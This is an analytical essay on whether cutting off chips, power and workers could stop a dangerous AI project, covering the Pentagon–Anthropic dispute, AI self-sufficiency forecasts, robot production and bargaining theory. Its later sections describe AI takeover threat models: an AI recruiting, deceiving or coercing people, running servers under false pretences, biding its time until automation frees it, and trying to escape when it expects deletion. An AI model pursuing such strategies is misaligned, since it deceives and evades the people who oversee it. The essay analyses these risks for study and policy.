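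Refusing only the project would cost NVIDIA little, but those other buyers could rent or resell chips to it. To prevent that, NVIDIA would have to police what its AI customers did with the hardware or stop selling to them altogether. Ending those sales would put most of the $89 billion at risk and could ruin the company.

Cloud companies that cut off OpenAI would lose part of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to spend on computing in 2026. They could offer the machines to other customers, but filling data centres built for one tenant might take time, and any lenders would still expect payment.

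If outsiders cut off a project, its users would lose a service, and how soon would depend on what was cut off. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A refusal to supply chips might not affect them for months, but a power cut at enough sites would affect them the same day. So the cutoffs that stop a project fastest are also the ones voters and businesses would notice soonest. Some users could switch to a rival's model if rivals had enough spare chips to serve them.

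The American government would also have to consider the economy. Brookings expects five technology companies to invest at least $700 billion in 2026, about 2% of US output. Much of this pays for imported chips, so halting it would reduce output by less than 2%, but the loss could still contribute to a recession. Stopping one project would do far less economic damage, because rivals could take over its chips and customers, unless it scared investors away from the whole industry.

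More of those investors are now ordinary savers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Shareholders, including pension funds, would lose money if a government cut the company off.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, while relying on it in a war. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and until early 2026 it was the only AI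 model cleared for classified work.

Pentagon officials seem to have recognised how dependent they were on Claude only in January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that had built Claude into its military software, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that the software might go down or refuse a task during the next operation. On a podcast, he described this as a "whoa moment" for the leadership (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

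The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop these too. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

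In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to yield to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The threat to compel sales also showed how much the Pentagon needed the model, because a customer with good alternatives has little reason to force a supplier to keep selling.

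On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider and told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Taken literally, this would have cut off Anthropic's computing, because Amazon and Google, which rent it chips, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. But according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, so the company kept its computing and the vast majority of its customers.

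The Pentagon found a replacement within hours, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Moving the military off Claude took much longer. The military kept using Claude to help identify targets after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic offered its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the change was complete.

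Accounts conflict over how quickly the military stopped using Claude. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven, the Palantir platform the military uses to organise intelligence, had switched months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran around the end of September (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). According to the same report, the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline.

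The government could act faster when its own operations were not at stake. In June, its directive on two new Anthropic models took effect almost at once. Removing Claude from the Pentagon took 220 days, even though the government had full authority over its own systems and the supplier had offered to help. That is slightly longer than the seven months outsiders had left to act in the earlier example. A government that believed the model itself was dangerous would presumably have moved faster, but it would have had to give up a tool it was using in combat.

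Neither side got the other to give way. Anthropic lost its military contracts and says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept its two restrictions and later raised from investors about 400 times the maximum value of the 2025 agreement. The Pentagon found other suppliers, though it kept using Anthropic until they were ready. Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he had promoted the switch.

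Anthropic probably could not have shut Claude down in the middle of a battle. The California judge, Rita Lin, found it undisputed that the company has no access to the model once the military has installed it on a national security system, and that it can enforce its usage limits only by contract. An installed model is therefore a stock input, like a chip, and Anthropic could have withheld only updates and support. A developer can, however, cut off a customer that uses its model over the internet.

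The courts disagreed about how much this matters. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The court reasoned that a supplier's potential to deny or limit something the government needs can count as a risk even if the supplier means no harm (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model, the court noted that the company had trained it and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC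 Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

If that ruling stands, a supplier's ability to withhold a product can be a legal reason to replace the supplier. Michael reached a similar conclusion independently of the court, calling it a mistake to have relied on a single model and saying he wanted several. A supplier may therefore soon lose some of its leverage if it makes a customer aware of it.

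### Chips in exchange for access

Tom Davidson, in a plan published by Forethought, wants middle powers to use American dependence on them while it lasts. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States might eventually produce about 99% of the world's output. For now, it needs Britain, other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help it beat China. He argues that in return for their chips and support, these countries should insist on buying the best AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

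Davidson thinks access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically important. AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and business relationships, most of which are outside the United States, and competition between AI companies could keep its price down. To secure access, middle powers could host data centres, use AI widely, buy stakes in AI companies and support American foreign policy.

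They would also need an alternative in case Washington refused, and the only one Davidson sees is China. They would threaten to send it the chips and chipmaking machines that now go to the United States. He admits this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. The threat is least convincing from Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips and relies on American support against a possible Chinese attack. Dutch and Japanese firms would also face American rules on foreign goods made with American technology.

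The threat also has a timing problem. If the United States ended AI access and its allies stopped sending chips, the allies would lose the service immediately, while American projects could run on installed chips for years. As a remedy at a later stage, Davidson suggests giving the allies switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington broke the bargain. That would reduce the project's $b_p$ from a year or more to zero. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its own plan is a US–China deal that would let each country destroy the other's newly built computing if the deal collapsed, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Davidson also mentions putting data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space.

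The United States would have to agree to the switches while it was still strong enough to refuse them. The switches would also have to resist tampering by the country that controls the buildings, and engineers haven't yet perfected even the tamper-resistant devices that Scher and colleagues propose for monitoring chips. A government that feared the switches might try to disable them or strike first.

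If Washington had already ended the allies' access, they would have no AI service left to lose by using the switches, though they would risk retaliation. If they used the switches to stop a dangerous project while they still had access, they would destroy a service that their own hospitals and companies used. Their threat to use the switches would therefore be more credible as a way to protect their access than as a way to stop a dangerous project.

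Davidson suggests that if this leverage ran out, middle powers should demand that superintelligence be unable to help the United States crush them. He sees two serious difficulties. The commitment would bind Washington only if no later government could retrain or replace the AI, which would mean permanently giving the AI political and military power. Outsiders also couldn't verify the commitment by inspecting a training run, because they would need to know whether the AI would win against people trying to overrule it.

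An edited version, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, suggests limiting the commitment to two years. That might outlast a software intelligence explosion, after which growth would again depend on chips and the allies would regain their leverage. The shorter commitment fits the evidence on chip cutoffs better than the original plan does, but it assumes that the United States wouldn't use those two years to build its own chip factories. One reader objected that the plan isn't worth any added risk of losing control of superintelligence, because making it safe matters far more than how countries share its benefits.

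### Does using more AI strengthen a country or bind it?

Davidson argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more AI companies would lose by cutting them off. This is true, but the middle powers would also have more to lose. Suppose a country provides 5% of an AI company's income and uses its models for work worth 3% of national output. If access ended, the company would lose that 5% until it sold the spare computing to other customers, which might take only weeks if computing were scarce. The country could lose up to 3% of its output until its firms had switched to something else, which took the Pentagon seven months. The country would therefore be in Bulgaria's position rather than Germany's.

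The company might not make the decision, either. Under American law, the government can order it to end foreign access, as it did in June, and the company's lost income would be only one of many considerations.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) advises middle powers to embed themselves so deeply in a superpower's supply chains or alliances that cutting them off would do the superpower unacceptable harm. It also warns that middle powers' strategies depend on access to computing and models that the great powers control. A country that sells a project something it can't replace increases what the project would lose in a break, while a country that buys from the project mainly increases what it would lose itself.

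Widespread use also creates the domestic pressure that Hirschman described. Firms that had reorganised their work around a model would lobby against any cutoff that threatened the model. Even after an order from the president, contractors didn't stop using Claude at once. Palantir's chief executive said after the blacklisting that the company was still using it, according to Quartz. If the leading project were an AI system pursuing its own aims, the outsiders' offices and armies might be running it, and they would have to remove it while they still depended on it.

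How a country adopts AI makes a large difference. Buying from several companies increases its $b_o$ and reduces its monthly loss, which is what Michael wanted for the Pentagon. Hosting data centres lets its government quickly cut off the part of the project's computing that is in the country. A country with enough hardware of its own could also keep a freely downloadable model running on it, which would give the country a usable substitute if it lost access to the best American model. Many Chinese models can be downloaded freely, and they have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

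## When would an AI project stop needing outside supply?

Outsiders who are willing to accept the losses from a cutoff still have to impose it while the project needs their supplies. The project stops needing them at the self-sufficiency threshold, which depends on which cutoff it has to survive and for how long. On the strictest definition, AI systems are self-sufficient only if they could outlive humanity. A project could withstand many cutoffs well before it met that definition.

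### If every human died

In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls an AI population fully self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely using the chips, power plants, factories and robots that already support it.

The essay, which appeared in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the work this would take. Robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power lines, generators and buildings that keep the chips running. At first, the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Over centuries, they would also have to cope with geomagnetic storms and pollution from their own industry.

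Cotra's definition of a self-sufficient AI population depends on what machines are already doing, not what AI could do in principle. If people were still maintaining the power plants by hand when they died, an AI system that knew how to do the work might not build robots fast enough to keep the grid running. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last a couple of years at most within the AI industry, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate themselves. In January 2026, she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

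An AI project needs far fewer new chips to maintain its computing capacity than to expand it, but making them takes nearly as many kinds of machine. If OpenAI lost 9% of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents each year, it would need about 157,000 new ones a year to replace them, less than an eighth of what it added in 2025. Making those chips would still take lithography machines, pure chemicals and packaging plants.

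### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra splits the automation of an industry into three steps. Let $h$ be the fraction of output that the industry would lose without its people, and $m$ the fraction it would lose without its machines.

| Step | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $h < 1$ | Machines alone can produce something, however slowly |
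| Parity | $m > h$ | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | $h < 0$ | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines cannot run a farm by themselves. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner cannot improve on a chess program's moves.

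Cotra applies the steps separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs (chip factories), the makers of fab equipment, and power plants. She expects these two to set the pace for every other industry. Research happens mostly on computers, while production also needs robots and machinery at enough sites.

She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and would not be totally shocked if it were already there. But her best guess is that today's AI agents would get stuck within weeks if nobody helped them. People may not notice when adequacy arrives, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just do it. She expects research parity a couple of years after adequacy and research supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would then mainly require building machines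 and putting AI in charge of them.

If a project reached research supremacy, its researchers could no longer slow it down by walking out, and its software might improve much faster, but it would still need chips and electricity from outside. Production adequacy comes closer to full self-sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it, because an automated chip industry would eventually run down if its chips failed faster than it could replace them.

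### Thresholds a project could cross sooner

A project that will need a supplier for only one more year doesn't have to replace that supplier permanently. The project may also be able to get what it needs without the supplier's knowledge.

| Threshold | Cutoffs it defeats | Cutoffs that still work |
|---|---|---|
| A stockpile that outlasts the window | New chips, spare parts, transformers, fuel if the site can store enough | Rented computing, grid power, water, network links |
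| A territory with its own power | Foreign fuel, electricity and cloud services | New chips and many parts |
| A territory with its own power and fabs | New chips as well | Lithography machines and servicing, materials the territory lacks |
| People whom the project pays, deceives or coerces | Refusals that depend on knowing the buyer, walkouts by technicians | Power cuts at any site outsiders have found |
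| Full self-sufficiency | All of them | None, which leaves only force |

Any project that owns its chips has a stockpile of computing, because most chips keep working for years. Electricity is much harder to store. A 1-gigawatt site running on diesel would need about 2.2 billion litres a year, enough to fill 73,000 road tankers. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and solar panels with batteries need no fuel. If a project had its own reactor, chips and spare parts, a refusal to sell it anything might have no effect within the 12-month window of the earlier example. The government of the place where the reactor stood would still have authority over the company and could send in the police.

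A state programme already has territory, so its need for outside supply depends on what lies inside its borders. The United States has plenty of gas but relies on fabs in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, while Taiwan has the fabs but relies on imported gas. A state with both fabs and power could keep running its existing lithography machines until they broke down, even if it lost access to new ones. But it would give up the benefits of trading with everyone else, which is one reason the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a self-sufficient project could outpace the rest of the world.

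An AI system pursuing its own aims would have to acquire territory. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, calls this an "AI headquarters", property where AI systems could safely run servers and factories. People working for the AI could buy or rent it in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise. The AI might also make a deal with a government for protection. With enough weapons and allies, the headquarters could become dangerous to attack, as many fairly small countries are today.

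Relying on people is probably the easiest threshold to cross, because it doesn't require better robots. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit helpers with money, lies, threats or a promise of better treatment once the AI was in charge. They could also deceive the company that ran them by making a server farm appear to earn money for its owner while the AI used it for something else. An AI system that did this would depend on outsiders just as much, but the people selling it chips and electricity would not know they had a reason to refuse.

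Cotra thinks AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. She also thinks they might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical jobs. An AI system would need full self-sufficiency only if it meant to kill everyone, because it would then be killing the people it depended on.

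### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, considers Cotra's forecast far too early. His median estimate for self-sufficient AI is about 50 years away, and he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10% and the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee agree on much of what a self-sufficient AI would need but disagree about how hard those things would be to get.

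Lee regards replicating the human hand as a central problem. The hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals people use. But robots may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and robots might likewise combine several kinds of sensor. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing designs useful.

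A robot with excellent hands would also need to be durable. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee describes a fleet of simple delivery robots he saw at George Mason University six years before the conversation. They worked well, and the company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that thin profit margins, maintenance labour and the work of making the robots more reliable and easier to repair slowed their spread. He also points to Waymo's self-driving cars, whose software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. Getting to 99.99% meant making a hundredth as many mistakes, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

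Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. When Cotra asked whether people should simply extrapolate once output was doubling steadily, Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable then, though repair costs might not. The extrapolation depends heavily on the doubling time. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Reaching 100 million a year would take 12 to 13 doublings, or a little over six years if output doubles every six months, as it had been, but about 25 years if it doubles every two years.

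Denain and Rivière think the six-month figure is probably an anomaly, because growth started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, not for useful work. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, whose output has doubled every ten months. If humanoid output grew at that pace, it would reach 100 million a year in about ten and a half years, close to Cotra's date. But her forecast also depends on the robots being useful and the rest of the supply chain being automated by then.

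Much of what fab workers know has never been written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by the time it is needed, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects AI to become good at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading and by trial and error. Lee wonders how much fabs would gain from AI, since he assumes that most routine tasks are already automated and that people are there to fix what goes wrong. Cotra's first reply works only if companies have already used AI in the fabs. A project that seized a fab without that preparation would also need its engineers,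 and might have to pay or threaten them.

### How many people would it still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She asked Lee whether an AI population might get by with a few thousand, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them while millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks a society like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with tens of millions of people rather than thousands. Robots might do 99% of a job and still need someone nearby for the remaining 1%. If a project needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine there. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or thread cables through crawl spaces.

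Suppose that 50 million people now do the necessary work and that robots take over 99% of it. The remaining 1% would occupy 500,000 people if they could all work in one place. Many more would be needed if the work were spread over thousands of mines, ports and substations, because even a site with five minutes of work a day must have someone available to do it.

If an AI project needs millions of workers in dozens of countries, those countries' governments keep some leverage. If it needs a few thousand, one cooperative government could provide them, or an AI system could recruit or coerce them itself. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it can't do without, and track that number over time.

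Cotra also describes a route that doesn't need humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests that these machines might eventually run the AI's own programs and reproduce within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. A project that had them would have little use for lithography machines or helium, so almost every supply cutoff would fail.

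Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such technology but thinks it could take decades. He notes that aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that hardly anyone has tried to settle such questions. Researchers have studied how capable AI might become much more closely than how difficult particular inventions are. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly how many AI workers there are and what tools they have, and estimating how long they would need. It cites the physicist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as an encouraging example. In 1903 he worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges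 that it picked successful examples.

### Robots in late 2026

AgiBot, a Chinese company, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had 43.1% of the world market by Counterpoint Research's count, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 22,500 shipments worldwide in six months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. If the second half matched the first, the 2026 total would be almost three times the 2025 figure, compared with four times if shipments had doubled every six months.

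Tesla began making its Optimus robot on production lines in Fremont, California, in 2026, and Elon Musk hopes to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. He has warned investors that growth will be slow and that reliability remains a central obstacle, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026). The robots made in 2026 will stay at the company for testing and data collection. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026) reports that Musk also acknowledges they struggle to complete varied tasks on their own.

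Twenty thousand a week is about a million a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable reducer went into one. Suppliers can expand. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people would run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots, which could speed it up later.

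The strongest evidence of useful work by robots comes from the American company Figure. Its robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they took part in more than 30,000 vehicle production cycles, according to La Opinión. They moved materials and did some assembly and inspection alongside people. This work is much narrower than keeping a power grid or a fab running. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, says his robots could be cleaning rooms as early as 2027, but he has a financial interest in promoting them.

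For now, robots would also create a new dependence. Chinese manufacturers shipped about 80% of humanoid robots in 2025, so an American project that wanted to replace its technicians quickly might have to buy from them. Once delivered, the robots would be a stock input like chips, but would lose their value much sooner if they needed frequent repairs.

### Forethought's three phases of industrial growth

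Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three phases in which AI could transform physical production. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, would assemble products atom by atom.

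In the first phase, a project still depends on human workers and on whoever governs them. But it could use those workers to build fabs and power stations much faster than it could today, which would bring the territorial threshold closer. AI guidance would help ordinary workers perform like the best ones, so the gain depends on how much better than average the best workers are. In the reader comments on *The industrial explosion*, David Manheim objected that the paper assumes skill follows a bell curve, when a few workers may be many times better than the rest. If so, the paper's tenfold estimate is too low.

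Autonomous factories remove the limit that the number of workers places on growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast they could multiply using the US government's record of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. The calculation looks for the fastest steady growth rate $g$ at which the economy can supply everything it needs. In simplified form,

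$$x = Ax + Dx + g\,Bx ,$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry, $Ax$ is the materials and energy that production uses up, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $g\,Bx$ is the new equipment needed for growth. Nothing is left over for people to consume. Binder finds that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction takes realistic amounts of time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double about every 20 months.

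Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and argues that it could then do physical work as well. Unlike Lee, he doesn't regard robot hardware as the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. He also thinks designers would rebuild production around machines instead of making robots use tools designed for human hands. Even so, he expects the whole economy's first doubling to take several years, because it would begin with very few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make more.

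Some jobs may be hard to automate, but Binder thinks this would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But this calculation doesn't account for where those workers live. If the remaining task took place in a Dutch optics workshop or a Chilean mine, outsiders could still withhold that work.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, discuss the case for output doubling every week. If machinery takes a time $\tau$ to produce its own value in new machinery, after allowing for wear, the doubling time is

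$$T = \tau \ln 2 .$$

Machinery that doubles every year reproduces its value in about 17 months, and machinery that doubles every week does so in ten days. To double every week, factories would have to be far simpler and faster than today's, run without waiting for people, put nearly all their output into growth and never run short of materials.

Living things show that physical copying can be this quick, since a population of fruit flies can double in days. Commenters on *The industrial explosion* argued that engineers might beat evolution, so biology shouldn't be treated as a speed limit. Epoch AI considers the comparison weak evidence in either direction. A fruit fly also has an easier task than a factory, because it eats food that a plant has already made, while a factory needs refined metal and pure silicon. Binder provides more direct evidence with a design for a minimal solar power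 system, which he calculates could double within weeks in an economy with abundant robot labour. A self-sufficient project would also have to make other things besides solar panels.

If the project's output doubled every week, it would grow about 1,000-fold in ten weeks, probably faster than outsiders could respond. The same growth would take a decade at one doubling a year, and outsiders could see the mines and factories being built.

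### Would the machines last without human logistics?

Sceptics of a quick AI takeover argue that the machines would break down long before they could rebuild an economy. Making robots and chips requires long supply chains, and running them requires power plants that people maintain. On this view, the grid would collapse within days of everyone's death, and most of the machines would stop working within weeks or months. An AI system that wrecked human industry would therefore destroy its own supplies.

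The usual argument that an AI project could do without outside supply starts with an AI as capable as a brilliant scientist that runs on one solar-powered chip and controls two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and a well-kept chip can also last many years. The robots could repair each other and collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set could run another copy of the AI. Remotely controlled $20,000 robots without fingers can already cook a meal. To make new chips, the AI could use electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with electrons instead of light. The machines are much easier to build than EUV machines but extremely slow. A human manufacturer could never make a profit on ordinary chips that way, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with these machines and accept the slow output.

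One sceptic suggested that a stranded AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, but later accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild in this way, though painfully slowly. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much hardware a capable AI would need. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, would need about 18 ordinary 400-watt panels if they produced a fifth of their peak output on average. A rack of 72 such chips would need about 1,300 panels, plus batteries for the night. Since today's best models need many chips to run at full ability, a scavenging AI would have to be far more efficient than they are or start with something close to a working data centre.

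Outsiders who imposed a cutoff would still be alive and could look for the AI system's solar panels, and their own AI companies would still have millions of chips. A system reduced to a few copies on scavenged hardware would survive the cutoff but lose its lead.

An AI system that left human industry alone would be harder to deal with. It could behave well for years while companies automated mines, fabs and power plants for their own profit, and act only when the machines no longer needed people. Outsiders could cut off its supplies during those years, but they would see no reason to.

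## Could the threat of a cutoff provoke a race or a first strike?

The leaders of a project that still needs outside supply have reason to fear losing it, and outsiders have reason to worry about what happens once the project no longer needs them. Either side might gain by moving first, even if both would prefer a deal to a fight, because nobody can make them keep a deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

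### Why a good deal can fail

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so some peaceful bargain should always be better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. They may misjudge each other because they hide their strength or exaggerate their resolve. They may also fight when they understand each other perfectly, if one of them is growing stronger.

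Let $p_1$ be the rising side's chance of winning a contest now and $p_2$ its higher chance later. Let $\delta$ be the weight that both sides give to each period relative to the one before, and $c$ the declining side's cost of fighting, on a scale where holding everything in dispute for one period is worth 1. The declining side does better to fight now if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2 .$$

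Suppose that control of everything in dispute is worth 1 this year and that each year counts for 90% of the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. Outsiders would defeat the project 60% of the time if they fought this year, but only 10% of the time from next year on. Fighting now is worth 6 to them, minus their losses in the fight. If they wait, the project can offer them everything this year, which is worth 1, but from next year it will leave them only what they could expect to win by fighting then, which is worth less than 1 today. They should therefore fight now unless they would lose about 5 by doing so, half the value of permanent control. The project can't solve this by promising to be generous, because nobody could hold it to the promise next year.

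In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence. It gives a more than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the country did, others could not enforce any treaty it had signed earlier.

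A project that is growing stronger than its rivals benefits from waiting, so it does best to avoid alarming anyone while chips keep arriving. After a chip cutoff, the project would keep its existing computing power but its rivals would begin to catch up, so its best chance of prevailing would come right after the cutoff. A threat that the project fully believes could have the same effect before anyone withholds chips.

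The danger grows if moving first also improves a side's odds. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the project wins with probability $p_f$ when it strikes first and $p_s$ when the outsiders do, no peaceful deal holds once

$$p_f - p_s > c_p + c_o ,$$

where $c_p$ and $c_o$ are the two sides' costs of fighting as shares of what is in dispute. If the project wins 70% of the time by moving first and 40% by moving second, every deal fails unless fighting would destroy at least 30% of what the two sides are arguing over. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently thought that striking first brought a huge advantage, they worried about it only late in the crisis. He thinks the fear of future weakness matters more often.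 Powell (2006) later argued that one basic mechanism lies behind both cases.

### What a threatened project can do

| Response | What makes it attractive | What it costs the project |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Long warning, and inputs that keep, such as chips | Money, and a surge in orders that suppliers can see |
| Speed up | A belief that it can finish before the cutoff binds | Less time for safety work |
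| Hide | Outsiders who can count chips but can't see software | The chance to prove that it is harmless |
| Bargain | Small demands, and outsiders who keep their word | Whatever it concedes |
| Strike | A cutoff that would ruin it, and odds that will only get worse | Retaliation, and the end of any deal |

The possible responses depend on who runs the project. A company can stockpile or speed up, but it has no army, and its closest equivalent to a strike would be suing the government or ending its customers' access. A state programme can do everything in the table. It might also combine responses, for example by negotiating over inspections while moving research to sites the inspectors don't know about.

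Stockpiling, speeding up and hiding can look like preparations for a bid for dominance, whatever the project intends. Outsiders who see a sudden surge in chip orders may bring their cutoff forward, and the project may have expected this. Such a race can start without malice on either side. Bargaining is the only response that makes outsiders feel safer, and the project will choose it only if it expects to be better off afterwards than if it refused.

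### An AI system that expects deletion

If a developer catches its AI system pursuing its own aims, the system can't respond to a broken promise by going to court, as a company can against a government, or by rearming, as a state can. The developer could promise to keep the system running, then retrain or delete it the next day. The developer can't rely on the system's promises either, because it can't read the system's intentions and may be less able to punish it as it becomes more capable.

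People who distrust each other often cooperate anyway because each can punish a betrayal later. Fearon points out that this doesn't work for gunslingers, since the victim of one betrayal is dead. A deleted AI system couldn't retaliate either. If it expects deletion whatever it does, even a 5% chance of escape is better than none, so it may act while it is still too weak to have good odds. A developer could reduce that incentive by storing a copy of the system instead of deleting it, but only if the system valued being stored and believed the offer.

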